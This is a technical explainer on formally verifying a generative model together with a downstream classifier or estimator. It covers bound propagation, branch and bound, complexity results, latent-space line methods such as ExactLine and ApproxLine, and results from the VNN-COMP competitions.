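# Which generative models can be verified together with a downstream classifier

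## What is proved when a generator and a classifier are verified together?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, even an infinite set that could never be tested one input at a time. For networks that read images, most of the research has dealt with small changes to a single picture. A verifier (the program that searches for the proof) takes one image of a handwritten 7 and a small number ε, and tries to prove that the classifier still outputs "7" as long as no pixel's value changes by more than ε. This property is called local robustness. It covers only images close to the original, so it doesn't show how the classifier treats a 7 in someone else's handwriting.

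Engineers who put such networks into cars and aircraft want a broader guarantee, for example that a network recognises a car five metres ahead in every image the camera might take of it. A proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and no formula defines the set of all images of a car five metres ahead. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, which studies an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance from the centreline and its heading error, but the controller reads an image of 128 pixels. To describe the controller's inputs directly, they would have had to define every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of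 Vision-Based Systems* that no analytical model maps a physical state to a camera image.

A generator can learn the missing map. It is a network that turns a vector of numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. If the generator replaces the camera, "all images of a car five metres ahead" becomes "all images the generator makes from this set of latent vectors". A verifier can handle the second description because the set of latent vectors is a box or ball.

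### The property

Write G for the generator, C for the classifier and Z for the latent region, the set of latent vectors under study. Feeding the output of G into C gives one composed network, which takes a latent vector and returns a label. If every image from Z ought to get the label c, the property to prove is

for every z in Z: C(G(z)) = c.

A classifier usually computes a score for each label and returns the highest-scoring one, so verifiers use the margin m(z), which is the score of c minus the highest score among the other labels. The property holds if m(z) > 0 for every z in Z.

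Some generators also take a condition, such as the distance d to the car, and some downstream networks return a number where a classifier returns a label. The property can then compare the output with the condition:

for every d in D and every z in Z: |C(G(d, z)) − d| ≤ ε.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for a composed network that takes one distance and four noise values, generates an image of a car at that distance, and estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. The images measure 32×32 or 64×64 pixels, so the verifier works with five input values instead of 1,024 or more.

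Until recently, the standard language for such queries allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge G and C into a single file first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) objected in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file differs from the files that run in the deployed system. Their new version of the language lets one query name several networks.

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every z in Z. "Counterexample" comes with a z for which the property fails, which anyone can check by running G and then C. "Unknown" means that the verifier did not have enough time, memory or precision to decide, so the property may be true or false. Tools often print "unsatisfiable" for a proof and "satisfiable" for a counterexample because they search for a failure, meaning a z in Z with m(z) ≤ 0. If no such z exists, the property is true.

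Terms vary slightly between papers. Geng and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on how well a controller meets its specification from a set of starting states. They label the set satisfying if the lower bound is at least zero, violating if the upper bound is below zero, and unknown otherwise. A set with one bad starting state among many good ones therefore stays unknown until someone splits it, whereas under the property above, the bad state is a counterexample that disproves the property.

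### What the guarantee covers

A proof covers only the images that G can produce from Z. Its relevance to a real camera depends on how closely those images match the ones the camera takes. G may be unable to produce some images that the camera could take, or may produce some that it couldn't.

The generator may be unable to produce some images that occur in practice. Katz and colleagues trained two small generators of runway images, and one appeared to produce only views between the painted dashes of the centreline. A proof using that generator would not have covered views of the dashes. To find such gaps, they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image each generator could produce, and kept the generator with the smaller distances.

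The generator may also make images that no camera would take, so a counterexample can be an artefact. In their first verification results, the same group found that latent values near the edge of the permitted range often gave flawed images, so they cut the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8].

Even a good generator does not settle what Z means. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out that the noise vector of a typical image generator has no direct physical meaning, so a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of lighting or weather. They built a generator whose latent values are physical quantities, which makes Z easier to interpret. Its fidelity is still an open question, because they compare generated images with held-out simulated frames and no theorem connects the generator to the camera.

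### How a verifier reaches an answer

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Because soundness is essential, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but a computer runs it with rounded floating-point numbers. Roy and colleagues warn that a property proved for the real-number function can be false for the network as it runs. Their language therefore requires users to state that they accept real-number reasoning.

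A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A complete verifier can still return "unknown" in practice, because reaching an answer may take too long.

A toy example shows how the main methods differ. Let the latent vector be a single number z between −1 and 1, and let the generator make an image of two pixels, p = ReLU(z) and q = ReLU(−z). ReLU, the most common activation function in these networks, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the classifier's margin be m = 1.5 − p − q. Since p + q is the absolute value of z, the margin never drops below 0.5 and the property is true. The verifier has to prove this from the layers alone.

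Constraint solving turns the question into a system of equations and inequalities that encode each layer, the condition that z lies in Z, and the condition that m ≤ 0. If the system has no solution, the property holds. Each ReLU adds two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches the combinations of these cases and uses each contradiction it finds to rule out other combinations. In the toy example, the solver finds that no combination allows m ≤ 0.

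Mixed-integer programming expresses the same either/or with a variable a that must equal 0 or 1. If a neuron's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, four inequalities determine its output y exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ x − l·(1 − a). Setting a = 1 gives y = x, and a = 0 gives y = 0. Only unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign within the region, need such a variable. Both approaches are complete for ReLU networks, but N unstable neurons can give up to 2^N combinations.

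Bound propagation avoids the search by starting from the bounds on z and computing bounds on each layer in turn. With plain intervals, p and q each lie in [0, 1], so m lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. This interval is sound because it contains the true range [0.5, 1.5], but it is too loose for a proof because plain intervals omit the fact that p and q cannot both be large. Better versions bound each neuron by straight lines. Here p ≤ (1 + z)/2 and q ≤ (1 − z)/2, so z cancels when the two are added, giving m ≥ 0.5. Bounds rarely cancel this neatly in larger networks, and bound propagation alone is not complete.

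Branch and bound restores completeness by splitting the problem. Splitting the toy region at z = 0 makes q zero on the right half and p zero on the left, so even plain intervals give m ≥ 0.5 on each side. A verifier can split the latent region like this, or it can split on an unstable neuron by treating "input positive" and "input negative" as separate problems. It keeps splitting until the bounds decide every piece or it finds a counterexample. The best performers at the 2026 competition combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors.

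Another of the competition's benchmarks, which joins a generator of sheared digits to a digit classifier, shows how much splitting matters. It has 72 cases, with an average time limit of five minutes each. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found all 8 counterexamples and proved 53 properties, leaving 11 cases open. Six more elaborate tools decided all 72 cases, according to Ladner and colleagues.

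### The function each kind of generator supplies

A verifier analyzes the function that a generator computes, regardless of how the generator was trained. The four main families of generators compute rather different functions.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. After training, the generator is an ordinary feed-forward network that maps one latent vector to one image in a single forward pass. The composed network consists of the layers of the generator G followed by the layers of the classifier C.

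A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder, which maps images to regions of latent space, together with a decoder, which maps latent vectors back to images. Only the decoder serves as the generator. Strictly speaking, its output is a probability distribution over images, described by a mean for each pixel and perhaps a variance. If the verifier takes the mean image as G(z), then G is a deterministic function of the same form as a GAN generator. The property needs restating if the system samples pixels from the distribution instead.

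A normalizing flow is an invertible function, so each image comes from exactly one latent vector, and the two must have the same number of dimensions. A 32×32 greyscale image therefore needs a latent vector of 1,024 numbers, whereas a GAN might use four. Many flows consist of coupling layers, which leave part of the vector unchanged and use it to transform the rest.

A diffusion model learns a denoiser, a network that takes a noisy image and a step number and helps to produce a slightly cleaner image. The full update at one step, including the network and the arithmetic around it, can be written as a function D. Generation starts from pure noise x_T and repeats x_{t−1} = D(x_t, t) until it reaches the finished image x_0. Because this applies the same network T times, a verifier that treats the generator and classifier as one function must unroll the generator into a chain of T copies with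 the classifier at the end. Some versions also add fresh noise at every step.

### Two early formulations

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, composed generators with classifiers of handwritten digits as an alternative to local robustness. They used one GAN generator per digit, with layers of 256, 512, 1,024 and 784 nodes. Their own classifiers had three hidden layers, from 32, 64 and 200 nodes in the smallest to 64, 128 and 512 in the largest. They called a classifier δ-correct if, for each digit c, it labels the image that c's generator produces from a random latent vector as c with probability at least 1 − δ, so the definition tolerates some failures. They estimated this probability by sampling, and 10,000 latent vectors give a precision of about one percentage point.

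All eight classifiers scored above 99% on the usual test set, which hardly separates them. On images from the plain GANs, scores ranged from 97.84% to 99.64%. On images from GANs also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, they ranged from 92.82% to 97.66%, and the three classifiers trained with the same augmentation scored highest. The generators may account for some of the shortfall, since five people who looked at 100 generated digits found 4 that were either rubbish or not identifiable as the intended digit.

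Their second definition is closer to the property above. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over a random latent vector z, every latent vector within ε of z gives a correctly labelled image. The condition on the vectors within ε of z is exactly the composed property, with Z a small box around z. They never ran a verifier on this definition, because one robustness check on a medium-sized network then took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a decent estimate of the probability needed tens of thousands of checks. Instead, they searched the composed networks for violations, by random steps and by following the gradient, and in under a minute found pairs of neighbouring latent vectors whose images got different labels.

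Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, objected that this tested only finitely many images, drawn from a latent space without meaning. They ran a verifier, but on a distance estimator rather than a classifier. The estimator used a 16×16 black-and-white image to tell how far a vehicle was from a lane marking. Their first generator took the distance and the vehicle's angle to the line as inputs and had two hidden layers of 64 nodes each. The distance estimator had one hidden layer of 64 nodes. They trained both networks on 10,000 images from a driving simulator.

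The property to be proved was that the estimate lies within 0.25 metres of the true distance for every distance and angle in a given rectangle. The space was divided into 400 such cells, and dReal checked each one. dReal is an SMT solver that handles smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent by splitting boxes down to a chosen precision. It proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. Because the inputs are physical quantities, each counterexample is a position of the vehicle. The failures clustered close to the line at negative angles and about three metres away at positive ones.

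A second experiment added random breaks in the painted line. No coordinate described the breaks, so Serrano and colleagues trained a conditional VAE whose decoder took the distance, the angle and one learned latent value that controlled the width of the break. They also added a convolutional layer to the estimator and relaxed the tolerance to 0.5 metres. Of 242 cells, dReal proved 89, refuted 88 and left 65 undecided.

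The first map took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at once. Proofs took longer than counterexamples. Going by the listed layers, the generator and the estimator together had about 8,600 weights. The smallest network in the 2026 sheared-digit benchmark has about 342,000 weights.

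## What makes the combined network slow or imprecise to verify?

A verifier can fail on a composed network because its bounds are too loose to decide the property, or because it runs out of time while splitting the problem to tighten those bounds. The two failures are connected, as adding one pixel to the toy generator shows.

### A three-pixel example

The generator now maps z in [−1, 1] to three pixels, p = ReLU(z), q = ReLU(−z) and r = z. For the earlier margin, 1.5 − p − q, plain intervals gave a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5, because they allow an image with p = q = 1, which the generator can't make. The lower bound is just as loose if a verifier analyzes the generator first and passes only each pixel's range to the classifier check, however good that check is. Linear bounds on the composed network avoid the problem because they express both pixels in terms of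 the same z.

Now let the margin be m = 0.4 − p + q + r. Since p − q and r both equal z, the last three terms cancel and the margin is 0.4 for every z. Bounding each pixel separately allows p = 1, q = 0 and r = −1 at the same time, which would make the margin −1.6.

Linear bounds do better, but here they aren't exact. They rest on linear relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with a region between straight lines. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0. The graph runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The line joining its two ends lies on or above it, which gives the upper bound

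y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x are valid lower bounds, and together with the upper bound they enclose a triangle. The bound y ≥ αx is also valid for any α between 0 and 1.

The verifier starts from the margin and works back towards the input, as Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. It replaces each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a positive coefficient with a lower line. Here p has coefficient −1, so the verifier uses p ≤ (z + 1)/2. The coefficient of q is +1, so it uses q ≥ −αz. The result is

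m ≥ 0.4 − (z + 1)/2 − αz + z = −0.1 + (1/2 − α)z.

The bound now depends only on z, and the verifier minimizes it over the latent region. The result is −0.6 with α = 0 or α = 1, and −0.1 with α = 1/2. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. But no slope gives a bound above −0.1 in this example, because at z = 0 the triangles allow p = 1/2 together with q = 0, which gives a margin of −0.1, although the real generator makes p = q = 0 there.

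Splitting at z = 0 removes the triangles. On the right half, p = z and q = 0. On the left half, p = 0 and q = −z. The margin is 0.4 on both halves. Plain intervals can also prove the property if the verifier splits the range of z finely enough. On a slice of width w, they give a lower bound of 0.4 − w on the margin, so they need six equal slices, while linear bounds need two.

Joining the networks preserves the links between pixels. Relaxation loses some of these links, and branching recovers them but creates more subproblems. The number of extra subproblems depends on the generator, the classifier and the latent region.

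### Unstable neurons

Only unstable neurons need a triangle relaxation. Every other ReLU is affine over the whole region, so the verifier can represent it exactly. In a related result, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that a verifier can decide reachability in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs. Once the verifier has fixed each ReLU as on or off, the network is affine and a linear program can decide the question. Stable neurons are fixed from the start, so only unstable ones add to the number of combinations.

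Two generators that make exactly the same images can differ a good deal in how hard they are to verify, because the number of unstable neurons depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes. In the toy example, p − q computes z with two unstable neurons, while a direct connection would need none. According to Ladner and colleagues, a program called Relusplitter makes test problems harder by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's function. In their 2026 benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 28 of the 96 true properties, while α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved all 96.

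### The worst case

For ReLU networks, the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every network. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, and no known polynomial-time algorithm solves that for every network either. Guy Katz (not the Katz who wrote the runway study) and colleagues stated the result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

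One half of the NP-completeness proof is showing that a solution can be checked quickly. The original argument was to guess an input and run the network on it, but it lacked a proof that a suitable input exists whose numbers have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, then use a linear program to find the input. A standard theorem about linear programs provides the missing limit on the digits.

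The other half has to show that the problem is as hard as any in NP. It encodes a logical formula as a network, with one input for each true-or-false variable. Since the inputs are real numbers, the network needs a component that singles out 0 and 1. The 2017 version used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and accepted any x for which the sum lay between 0 and ε. This was meant to accept only values near 0 or 1, but it accepts every x from 0 to 1. For example, x = 2ε gives 0. Sälzer and Lange's replacement, ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

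Verification is already hard in this sense for very small networks. Sälzer and Lange's proof needs only one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to any input region that contains an open set, with a simple threshold on the output. A margin property over a latent box has that form, so verification remains hard in the worst case even if the box is made smaller. Removing the activation functions avoids this hardness. The network then computes an affine map, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that each of the usual verification questions becomes a linear program.

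Feeding one ReLU network into another gives a larger ReLU network, so properties of the combined network belong to the same class as those of a single network. The repaired proof covers every piecewise affine activation, including the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero. However, the combined problem is larger. If the generator has N_G unstable neurons and the classifier has N_C, the number of combinations of active and inactive states can reach 2^(N_G + N_C).

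Worst-case results are a poor guide to how long a particular proof takes. The 2026 competition included a benchmark of random logical formulas with 2 to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer, much as in the hardness proof. Four tools decided all 100 cases, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per case. These formulas would be easy for dedicated logic solvers, so the result is not evidence that the tools could decide larger ones as quickly. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties.

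### Latent dimension

Splitting the latent region works well when z has few components. Dividing each axis into ten slices gives 100 boxes in two dimensions, but 10^784 boxes in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 28×28 image.

No verifier cuts every axis evenly. Branch and bound cuts only the boxes that remain undecided, or splits on neurons instead. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits the inputs on smaller networks and the ReLUs on larger ones. They also describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a subproblem where the property already holds. It works with both kinds of splitting, and it reduced total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

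Dimension matters even to a cleverer method because ReLU networks divide the latent space into pieces, and more dimensions allow more pieces. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line in a two-dimensional latent space. A hundred such boundaries divide a two-dimensional space into at most 5,051 pieces and a four-dimensional space into at most 4,087,976. The first layer's output is affine on each piece, and the next layer's neurons divide the pieces further. With n neurons in each of h hidden layers and d latent dimensions, the number of pieces can grow like n^(hd).

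A verifier can list all the pieces and solve a linear program on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this crude method is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logical problems require exponential time. Under that assumption, no algorithm that works for all networks can keep d out of the exponent of its running time.

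The formula also shows that adding a generator can greatly reduce the maximum number of pieces, despite the extra layers, because the combined network has fewer inputs. For a classifier with three hidden layers that reads 784 pixels, the exponent over an unrestricted region of images is 3 × 784 = 2,352. With a generator in front that has three hidden layers and four latent values, the exponent is 6 × 4 = 24. Both exponents give only a maximum, and a small region around one image may touch very few pieces. Even with the generator, the maximum for 100 neurons per layer is 10^48 pieces, far too many to enumerate.

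### Width of the region

Widening the latent region around the same centre loosens the bounds because it makes more ReLUs unstable and enlarges the triangle relaxations of those already unstable. Suppose the input of a ReLU ranges over an interval with centre c and half-width w. The neuron is unstable only if w is greater than |c|, and its triangle then has area (w² − c²)/2, which grows with w.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input ranges over [c − w, c + w], with c = 0.3. When w = 0.5, the input can be negative or positive, so the neuron is unstable and its triangle relaxation has an area of 0.08. When w = 0.25, the input is always positive and no relaxation is needed. Engineers usually want the wider region because it covers more images, but they must then accept looser bounds or split the region into more pieces. Halving a d-dimensional box along every axis produces 2^d boxes, so the work grows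 especially fast when the region is wide and the latent space has many dimensions.

### Depth

A verifier needs the interval [l, u] for a ReLU's input to draw the triangle. It computes the interval from bounds on the earlier layers. If those bounds are loose, the interval is too wide, so the triangle is too large and a stable neuron may look unstable. The next layer's intervals are then even wider.

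Interval bounds can widen rapidly with depth even when the network's true output range stays the same. The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its output stays between 0 and 1 however many times it is applied. Interval bounds after one, two and three applications are [−2, 2], [−6, 4] and [−14, 8], and after ten they are [−2046, 1024]. Linear bounds with slope 1/2 keep the range at exactly [0, 1] at every depth, but with slope 0 or 1 the upper bound is 2 after one application.

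In a composed network, the classifier's first layer starts from pixel bounds that have already passed through every layer of the generator, so they include any looseness that built up there. The verifier can therefore treat classifier neurons as unstable even when they are stable on every image the generator can produce.

Depth also adds complexity that better bounds can't remove. Ten copies of T in a row contain only 20 ReLUs, but their graph has 1,024 straight pieces. Froese and colleagues prove that with unlimited depth, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with a single input ever gives a positive output. Exact analysis is therefore not guaranteed to be fast in general, even along one line in latent space.

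In experiments, adding layers did not always reduce the number of proofs. Shi and colleagues tested image classifiers with 100 neurons per layer on up to 100 hard cases each. Going from four layers to six cut the number of cases proved from 49 to 10 for networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, but raised it from 58 to 64 for sigmoid networks. They removed the easy cases separately for each network, so the deeper and shallower networks were tested on different cases. Training may also have made some networks easier to verify than others.

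### Operations that are not piecewise affine

A ReLU becomes exactly affine after a single split, but many other operations never do, however many times the verifier splits. One example is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Image generators often use it or the hyperbolic tangent to keep pixel values within limits. A verifier can enclose the sigmoid between two lines on any interval, and splitting the interval brings the lines closer together, but a gap always remains. If the property holds by a wide margin, the verifier can prove it despite the gap, but a margin close to zero may require a great many splits.

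Products are awkward for another reason. In an ordinary layer the network multiplies a varying number by a fixed weight, which is an affine operation. If both factors vary, with x at least l_x and y at least l_y, the verifier can use the plane

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The error of this bound is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), so it grows with the range of both factors together.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, contains many products of values that both depend on the input. It first multiplies pairs of vectors computed from the input to get scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Finally, attention multiplies the weights by another set of such vectors. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) relaxes the two matrix products and the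 softmax, and describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) attributes most of the difficulty to the softmax and addresses it with the idea behind the three-pixel example. Earlier methods bound the softmax outputs with lines or curves, then combine those bounds into a bound on the quantity of interest. *Vertex-Softmax* combines the outputs first and computes the exact minimum of the combination over the permitted scores. This is feasible because raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the combination in only one direction, so the minimum lies at a corner of the box of scores. No sound method that uses only the range of each score can find a better bound. However, the scores all depend on the same latent vector, and separate ranges discard that link.

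### Branching on general operations

Until recently, most branch-and-bound verifiers could split only on ReLUs. For other operations, they had to accept the first bounds they computed or split the network's input. Shi and colleagues' GenBaB splits on the input of any nonlinear operation, including either factor of a product.

The only sensible place to split a ReLU is at zero, but the best place to split a sine or a sigmoid depends on the interval. GenBaB chooses the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two resulting pieces. It precomputes these points for a grid of intervals and stores them in a table, which it reuses for every later query on that network. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer.

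The verifier must also choose which neuron to split, and fully evaluating every candidate would take too long. During its first pass, GenBaB saves linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. To score a candidate, it recomputes the relaxation only for the operations that directly follow the neuron, then uses the saved bounds instead of propagating back through the earlier layers. This gives a fast estimate of how much the split would tighten the output bounds.

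The improvement was greatest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 hard cases without branching. It proved 9 when it split at midpoints and chose neurons by an older rule, 56 with the new rule for choosing neurons, and 60 when it also used the precomputed split points.

Vision transformers gained even more, but in the small networks tested, nearly all of the gain came from branching on the ReLUs between the attention layers. Across four networks, Shi and colleagues had 300 cases that were neither easy to prove nor broken by a known attack. α,β-CROWN proved 22 of them without branching, 235 when it branched only on ReLUs, and 242 when it branched on every operation. The remaining 58 cases may be true properties that the bounds were too loose to prove, or false ones whose counterexamples the attack missed.

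### Support in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which now includes GenBaB, can branch on general nonlinear operations and handles transformers. PyRAT has relaxations for sigmoid, softmax and other functions, but on larger networks it branches on ReLUs. Some entrants to the 2026 competition still support a narrower range of networks. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and nnenum is also built for ReLU networks.

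Two benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues' report test the more general operations. One tests the local robustness of two vision transformers on small colour photographs. The other joins a ReLU network that predicts settings for an electricity grid to a component that uses sigmoids, squares, sines and cosines to compute how far those settings violate physical limits. The table gives the number of cases each tool decided.

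| Verifier | Vision transformers (200 cases) | Electricity grid (69 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 68 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 66 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 40 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 48 |
| n2v | 20 | 16 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but that figure is hard to trust. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof there, and ACT was penalized ten times for incorrect answers on other benchmarks.

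The transformers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, but the strongest of the other tools still left 77 of the 200 cases unresolved with a limit of 100 seconds per case. The same tool left one case unresolved on the electricity benchmark, where the nonlinear operations come after an ordinary ReLU network and involve no attention.

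## How much can be proved along a line in latent space?

Verification becomes much easier when the latent region has only one dimension. Suppose one latent vector gives a face turned to the left and another gives the same face turned to the right. A good generator maps the line segment between them to the views in between. When the generator and the classifier are both piecewise affine, a verifier can often compute the classifier's exact output for every image along the segment.

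### A segment becomes a chain

An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so a verifier only has to map the two endpoints. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates changes sign. Each coordinate is linear along the segment, so it changes sign at most once. A layer of n ReLUs can therefore turn one segment into a chain of at most n + 1 segments, and the next layer can bend each of those again.

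*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm called ExactLine that is based on this fact. It records each position on the original segment as a number α, from 0 at Q to 1 at R.

1. Start with a single piece, from α = 0 to α = 1.
2. At an affine layer, apply the layer to the endpoints of every piece. This adds no new pieces.
3. At a ReLU layer, take each piece in turn and call its endpoints a and b. For every coordinate i in which a and b have opposite signs, cut the piece at the fraction β = −a_i/(b_i − a_i) of the way from a to b. Then apply the ReLU to all the endpoints, old and new.
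4. Convert each β to a position on the original segment. If the piece runs from α₁ to α₂, the cut lies at α₁ + β(α₂ − α₁), because affine maps preserve ratios along a line.

The paper's example is a small network that scores loan applicants by age and income. Q is a 20-year-old who earns $30,000, and R is the same person at 30 earning $50,000. The affine layer maps Q to (−1, 4) and R to (2, −2). The first coordinate changes sign a third of the way from Q to R and the second changes sign two thirds of the way, which divides the segment into three pieces. After the ReLU, the chain runs from (0, 4) through (0, 2) and (1, 0) to (2, 0).

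Once ExactLine has processed the whole composed network, every class score is affine on each piece. The gap between the score of label c and the score of any other label is also affine, so it is smallest at an endpoint of the piece, and the verifier only has to compare scores at the endpoints. If c has the highest score at all of them, the property holds on the entire segment. If another label scores higher at any endpoint, that point is a counterexample. For the three-pixel generator, ExactLine finds the cut at z = 0 automatically and has only three points to check.

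This method is sound and complete with exact arithmetic, but the actual program uses floating-point numbers, so it may misplace a cut slightly. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect these errors to be harmless in practice but do not guarantee it.

ExactLine can also reveal behaviour that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and varied the distance to the other aircraft. Within a long stretch where the network advised a weak left turn, they found a short stretch, missed by evenly spaced samples, where it advised a strong one.

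### How many pieces there are

If every layer cut every piece as often as possible, h layers of n neurons would produce (n + 1)^h pieces. For three layers of 100 neurons, this limit is about a million. The limit grows polynomially with width when the number of layers is fixed, but exponentially with depth. Repeating the function T does produce exponentially many pieces, and *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a similar network with four neurons per layer and 4^L pieces after L layers.

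Both networks have carefully chosen weights, and networks with random weights behave very differently. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) shows that the average number of pieces along a line in a randomly initialized network grows in proportion to the number of neurons, however they are divided into layers. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) gives a more precise count for very wide random networks with one input, roughly the number of neurons plus one. By that estimate, three layers of 100 neurons would give about 300 pieces.

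Trained networks can have more pieces than random ones, so it is important to measure trained networks directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces along the line from a black image to a test photograph for three classifiers of small colour photographs, and found averages of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065. ExactLine often took only seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change of input.

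Large classifiers of full-size photographs took over an hour. Most of that time was spent on max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each small window and add a cut whenever a different value becomes the largest. The program also stores a full set of activations for each of thousands of endpoints. This could take hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program divides the segment into parts and processes them separately.

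The generator adds pieces to the path before the classifier processes it. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) expect better generators to add more pieces, because a path through realistic images has to bend a lot.

### Merging pieces into boxes

Mirman and colleagues designed ApproxLine to keep the chain short, and published a later version, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021). The method keeps a list of segments and boxes at each layer. It cuts the segments the same way ExactLine does and passes the boxes through the layer with interval arithmetic, which never creates new boxes.

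Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine works along each chain that has more than 1,000 endpoints, replacing short segments with boxes that contain them and merging neighbouring boxes. A box stops growing when it reaches a segment above a chosen length or has absorbed a chosen share of the endpoints. With no merging, the method gives the same answer as ExactLine. If it puts the whole starting segment into a box, it becomes plain interval arithmetic.

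Merging only short, adjacent segments matters because the path of images is far from straight. Any convex set that contains the two end images also contains every blend of them, including the average of a face turned left and a face turned right, which looks like neither. Mirman and colleagues tried three methods that enclose the whole path at once in a convex set called a zonotope, and none of them proved anything. Cutting the segment into short stretches first would exclude many of the blends. The branch-and-bound tools that lead today's competition can do this, but the 2020 comparison does not include any of them.

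ApproxLine can also bound how often the classifier is right. If the latent vector is equally likely to lie anywhere on the original segment, each piece gets a weight equal to its share of that segment. Cutting a piece divides its weight in proportion to length, and merging pieces adds their weights. The final result gives the exact distribution of probability along each remaining segment, but only the total probability inside each box.

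In the paper's small example, a ReLU layer leaves a chain of six segments. ApproxLine merges the first five into a box with weight 0.6 and keeps the last segment, with weight 0.4. The classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box, so the probability of a right answer is at least 0.6. The last segment crosses the decision boundary, and the verifier can add exactly the part of its weight that lies on the correct side. If the box had crossed the boundary instead, its 0.6 would have counted towards the upper bound but not the lower one. In general,

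lower bound = e + total weight of the boxes that lie entirely on the correct side,

upper bound = e + total weight of the boxes that lie at least partly on the correct side,

where e is the weight of the correct parts of the segments. The true probability always lies between the two bounds, whereas an interval estimated from samples has a small chance of missing it.

### Tests on faces

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on 64×64-pixel celebrity photographs from CelebA. Their generators had 32 or 64 latent dimensions and were either VAEs or autoencoders trained adversarially, as in a GAN. Both kinds used the same decoder design, with 74,128 neurons. A second network with 24,676 neurons detected 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", bringing the total to 98,804 neurons.

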